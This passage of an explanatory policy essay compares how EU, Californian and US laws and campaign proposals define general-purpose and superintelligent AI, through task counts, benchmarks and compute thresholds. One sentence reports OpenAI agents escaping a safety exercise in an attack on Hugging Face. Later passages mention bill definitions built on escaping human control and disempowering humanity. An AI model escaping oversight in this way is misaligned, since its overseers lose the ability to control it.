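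When dangerous and general abilities rise together, the choice of weights barely affects the ranking. If one system passes every domain that another passes, and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. In the table, each of the four general models passes every domain that the previous one passes.

| System | Ordinary domains passed | Dangerous domains passed | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 10 |
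|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| General model 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| General model 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| General model 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Narrow tool (system B) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The general models stay in the same order at every weight, while the narrow tool rises from last place to third and then to second as the weight increases. The choice of weight therefore matters mostly for specialised systems, and a trigger gives a clear answer for those without weights.

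Developers can also separate the two kinds of ability on purpose. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created the test of hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They also trained models to forget such material, which sharply lowered the models' scores on that test with little loss on general tests. A general model trained this way would resemble system A, but an evaluator would need to run the hazardous-knowledge test to know that the training had worked.

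## What have lawmakers and campaigners used to draw the line?

In an early draft of the EU's AI Act from December 2022, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, defined general-purpose AI by its "generally applicable functions". The draft gave seven examples: recognising images, recognising speech, generating audio, generating video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. Uuk and colleagues object that this definition might cover linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data. Fitting a line to monthly sales figures detects a pattern, and the draft set no minimum number of functions.

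Companies weren't sure how to apply the draft either. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey of European start-ups in which 45 per cent said their systems were general-purpose and 13 per cent didn't know. Few start-ups in 2022 had anything like ChatGPT, so many of the 45 per cent probably had narrow products.

### Ten tasks from an official list

In 2022, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed adding a minimum number of tasks to the definition of a general-purpose system. A system would qualify if people could reasonably expect it to do a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example ten or more, without substantial modification. Every task counts equally, and whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide the tasks.

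The EU had no such list, so Uuk and colleagues looked for existing ones. Besides O\*NET's task statements and work activities, they considered BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tests for language models. Its tasks include finding the legal moves in a chess position and working out whether a random logical expression is true or false. Ten tasks are about 5 per cent of the collection. A chatbot could pass ten easily, but a system that drives cars and reads X-rays might pass none, because BIG-bench covers only language.

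They also considered the categories of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. The paper lists seven, including computer vision, language and speech, so a system could reach ten only if the evaluator counted subcategories. Two of the seven, hardware and environment, are hardly tasks.

Moës considered the ten-task rule a temporary solution. He preferred to call a system general-purpose if it scored above some percentage on a standard EU test of generality, run by a new European Benchmarking Institute. An overall score would replace the count of passes, so the institute would have to decide how much each part of the test contributes. As with MMLU, a system could do well by being good at the subjects with the most questions.

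Counting tasks is only one of the four approaches that Uuk and colleagues compare:

| Approach | Question about the system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many distinct tasks can it do? | Someone has to write the list and keep it up to date |
| Performance | How well does it do them? | Each task needs a suitable test and a pass bar |
| Adaptability | How easily does it take on new tasks? | Some general systems adapt poorly |
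| Emergence | Does it gain unplanned abilities as it gets bigger? | Nobody can reliably tell in advance |

AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, is an example of adaptability. A regulator who counted only its stated purposes would have counted one, but players found that with the right prompts they could get it to do most of what GPT-3 could do.

Uuk and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for each of the four approaches and calling a system general-purpose if it passes any one of them. This rule is very inclusive, because a system needs to pass only the easiest test. They acknowledge that a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report, though a bad one, so it might pass a test of quantity that ignored quality. They add that a count of tasks must take performance into account, but that would merge the quantity and performance tests into one.

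### The EU's definition and the compute criterion

The final EU AI Act doesn't specify which tasks, or how many, make up a "wide range of distinct tasks". Instead, recital 98, an explanatory passage, says that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word in a text.

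Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output allows such a wide range of abilities. The Commission wanted a test that many companies could apply easily, but admits that the number of operations, known as training compute, is an "imperfect proxy" for generality.

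A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations only after about 17 trillion tokens. With 2 trillion, which is still a large amount of text, it uses 1.2 × 10²² operations. Recital 98 would arguably cover that model, but the guidelines' criterion doesn't.

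The Commission's earlier working paper would have included it, because its threshold was 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission says the models below 10²³ in its earlier examples came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider them representative of what the Act should cover. That reasoning is sensible for deciding whom to regulate, but it has little to do with how broad a model is. Even the higher threshold covers many models. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 at that level and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

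The European Commission also uses compute for modified models. According to its answers to common questions, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. The alternative, asking whether the model's behaviour has changed enough to make it a new model, is the subject of another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection.

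The definition kept the same wording when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines are not binding, so a company that disagrees with the Commission's reading could ask the EU's Court of Justice what "a wide range" means.

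### The exceptions bring the tasks back

A model that meets the compute criterion is still not general-purpose if it exceptionally lacks generality, and a model that misses the criterion is general-purpose if it exceptionally has it. The guidelines illustrate this with eight narrow models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations:

| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
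| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Sharpens images | Yes | No |
| Repairs damaged images | Yes | No |
| Composes songs with lyrics | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

The criterion gives the wrong answer for six of the eight cases. The cases show that its second half, the type of output, is a rough filter, but they don't show how often the criterion is wrong in practice, because the Commission chose them to explain the exceptions. The Commission even treats the image sharpener as meeting the criterion, although the criterion mentions only models that make images from text and a sharpener starts from another image.

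Applying an exception requires judging directly how broad a model's abilities are. The guidelines treat transcribing speech as a narrow set of tasks, which seems right, but a model might transcribe 90 languages, label the speakers, add punctuation and translate the result into English. Its developer would call all of it transcription, while a rival might count four tasks, or several hundred if each language counts separately. Under the guidelines, most models can be classified without a list of tasks, but the Commission also has no list to use in the cases that are hardest to decide.

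### A test with four domains

The most detailed attempt to measure the Act's "wide range" directly is the study by Burden and colleagues. To reduce the work for developers, they cut their fourteen mental abilities, which included memory, planning and understanding other minds, to four:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression
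- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The choice of domains greatly affects what counts as general. Three of the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues concern memory, but none of these four does, so a model that retains nothing between sessions would not score lower here.

Before any testing, Burden and colleagues exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, whether in words, speech or examples. This step would rule out a chess program, and it removes many other narrow systems without requiring a list of domains. They then test the remaining models and score the results with Annotated Demand Levels, a method that rates how much of each ability a question demands. A model needs to be competent in only one medium, such as text or speech, to get credit for a domain.

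They then try two kinds of aggregation rule. One averages the ability scores and compares the result with a threshold, and the other counts how many domains reach it. For the first rule they compare the ordinary average with the stricter geometric and harmonic means. The choice turns out not to matter. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and none of the fifteen models changes sides at any of them when one mean replaces another. The threshold matters a great deal:

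| Model | Average ability | At 3.5 | At 4.0 | At 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
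| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| LLaMA-3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The distilled models are small models trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. Five older or smaller models omitted from the table also fail at every threshold shown.

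Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as the level that best fits what regulators and users mean by general-purpose, and name GPT-4o as a model that qualifies, but their own figures put it at 3.90. The discrepancy matters because all four models that do pass at 4.0 are reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length before they answer, so the test at that level mostly separates reasoning models from others. Few people would call a 14-billion-parameter distilled model general-purpose but not GPT-4o.

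With a threshold of 4.0, this test would not classify LLaMA-3.1 as general-purpose, which is even harder to accept. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes it to be one of the most capable models, with systemic risk. If the regulator used this test, the duties for systemic risk would not apply to the model.

A lower threshold, between 2.85 and 3.63, would be easier to defend on these data. No model scores in that range, so any threshold within it gives the same verdicts, and small measurement errors would rarely change them. It would still exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model that made ChatGPT famous for doing a bit of everything. Later models may well score in that range.

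### Three of four, or how many of six?

For the second kind of rule, Burden and colleagues suggest requiring a pass in at least three of the four domains, since even the best models have occasional weak areas. Elsewhere they mention two passes as an example. But they tested the rule on six scores, because they scored comprehension separately from expression and logical reasoning separately from quantitative reasoning. They describe the rule as "at least N out of 5" domains, even though N runs from 1 to 6.

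This makes it impossible to read the effect of "three of four" from their results. Three quarters of six is 4.5, and the nearest whole numbers don't correspond to the same models:

| What the model fails | Passes out of six | Passes out of four, if both halves must pass | Passes out of four, if one half is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4 | 3 | 3 |
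| Attention and search, and conceptualisation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Expression and quantitative reasoning | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A model that passes four of the six entries can therefore pass two, three or four of the four domains. The division also changes the weights. With six entries, language and reasoning each make up a third of the total and the other two domains a sixth each, while with four entries each domain makes up a quarter.

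In the study by Burden and colleagues, no required number of passes out of six gives the same verdicts as "three of four". So the study doesn't bear out their remark that different readings of "tasks" can give the same verdicts if "wide range" is adjusted to match. If the Commission adopts the test, it should state the number of domains, how the halves combine and the threshold in one sentence.

### American laws

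California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has similar wording. It regulates "foundation models" above a certain size, and defines them as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The law doesn't list those tasks or specify how finely to divide them or how to weight them.

California's "adaptable" covers more models than the EU's "capable of competently performing". A language model trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions, does most tasks badly but is easy to adapt. It would already meet California's definition, but a company could argue that it doesn't meet the EU's because it isn't yet competent at much.

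Disputes of this kind are unlikely in California, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the Commission's criterion for generality. Training on that scale is so expensive that companies mostly do it for models they can sell for many purposes, so the law's wording about tasks probably excludes very few models that meet the compute threshold.

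President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also combined the two. It covered models "applicable across a wide range of contexts" that could be good at tasks posing serious risks, and required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, and the models didn't have to be good at anything else. The lower threshold gave a dangerous domain extra weight without computing a weighted sum.

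### Proposals to keep AI narrow

Campaigners who want to ban building the most powerful AI systems need a definition that still allows useful tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would ban systems that are strong in all three and allow those that are strong in only one or two. A protein-folding program is very capable but neither general nor autonomous, so the ban would not cover it.

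Aguirre's rule gives equal weight to capability, autonomy and generality, and applies only to systems that meet the bar for all three. Whether it bans a system that is already capable and autonomous therefore depends on the bar for generality. Waymo's car, for example, could score 2 or 3 for generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, depending on how finely someone divides driving. If the ban started at 3, a finer division could make the car illegal. Aguirre also proposes a fixed limit of 10²⁷ operations for training, which doesn't depend on such judgements.

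The campaign group ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One of its measures would forbid "unbounded" systems, roughly those whose developers can't justify in advance what the system will be unable to do. The test uses a list of dangerous abilities, and a system fails if its developer can't rule out every one. A developer could easily show that an image classifier can't break into computers. Showing the same for a model trained on most of the internet would be much harder, so the rule would restrict general systems without anyone having to count what they can do.

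The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Breadth would matter when granting exceptions, which could cover fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Officials would have to decide whether a proposed medical model is limited to medicine. That could be difficult, since a model that talks to patients needs to understand a great deal besides medicine.

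### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Their announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

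*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The phrase "domains or tasks" leaves open how finely to divide a system's abilities, since tasks are usually much smaller than domains. A spreadsheet program already outperforms people at hundreds of kinds of calculation. Nobody would call it superintelligent, but to exclude it, a court would have to decide that those calculations are all one domain.

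Whether today's language models meet the definition also depends on the list of domains. The best models already match people across a broad range of academic subjects, such as those in MMLU, but none of those that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee. The word "match" also sets a lower bar than "superintelligence" suggests, because the definition would make a system illegal even if it were only as good as people.

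Another Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines superintelligence in nearly the same words but requires human-level performance across "most domains or tasks". It also requires the ability to act autonomously for long periods and the potential to escape human control by changing itself. "Most" implies more than half, although applying that threshold still requires a list of domains or tasks. "A broad range" sets no minimum share, so a regulator could decide that ten domains out of a thousand are enough.

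The second definition in the Sanders and Casar bill avoids these problems. It covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. That single ability is enough, so the definition needs no list of domains or minimum breadth. However, nobody can test this ability directly, so a developer would have to infer it from smaller abilities.

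The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). A list of traits is more practical than a broad definition, as long as an evaluator can test for each one. According to the same article, Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. That ban would apply to one activity, regardless of how many domains a system is competent in.

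### Compute as a substitute for counting

Nearly all of these texts fall back on compute at some point, but at very different levels:

| Rule or proposal | Operations in training | Consequence above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ | Normally general-purpose, if the type of output fits |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | 10²⁴ | Banned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk |
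| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier model, with safety duties |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Banned |

A developer would have no duties under SB 53 for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations but would have strict ones in the EU, and the draft agreement would ban the model. A compute threshold removes the need to divide domains, but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will still disagree about where to set it.

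Training compute has advantages over a count of domains. Splitting mathematics into three domains doesn't change how many operations a training run took. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and can't lower it by making the model fail on purpose. Compute is also a fair guide to ability for models of the same family. The average in the study by Burden and colleagues rises from 1.61 for the smallest LLaMA model to 3.73 for the largest, and from 2.85 to 4.40 for the distilled models.

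The relationship is much weaker between families. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scores higher than a LLaMA model with 11 billion. The distilled model with 14 billion scores higher than LLaMA-3.1 with 405 billion, although by the formula above, training its underlying model took only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twenty-fifth as many as LLaMA-3.1. Both are far above 10²³, so the Commission's criterion treats them the same, but a higher threshold could cover only the weaker model.

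The systems that compute wrongly counts as general are specialised ones with a lot of training, such as the speech transcriber. It can also miss broad systems that needed little training. Gato, which learned 604 tasks, used only about 4 × 10²¹ operations, a twenty-fifth of the Commission's threshold. Whether that is an error depends on the count. Gato passes Moës's test of ten tasks many times over if each Atari game is a task. If playing games is one task, captioning images another, chatting a third and controlling robots a fourth, it doesn't come close. (As a research model, Gato would be outside the Act anyway until someone put it on the market.)

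Bundles of models can also escape the threshold. If a company trained 57 subject programs with 10²² operations each, the whole product would have taken 5.7 × 10²³ operations, but no single model in it would reach 10²³. If the Commission noticed the product, it could still treat the switch and programs as one model, or apply the exception for models below the threshold.

Thresholds also go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so broad models can fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring a growing number of narrow models above it. The Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and dozens of models were about to exceed it. Raising a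 number is easier than rewriting a list of tasks, but the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold.

The Commission noted in a footnote to its guidelines that it may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Benchmarks would be most useful for models whose breadth is hard to judge from compute. A company that thinks its large speech model is narrow could run a published test on it, and a small model suspected of being general could be tested the same way. Most models would still be classified by compute, so the choice of domains would affect only these exceptions.
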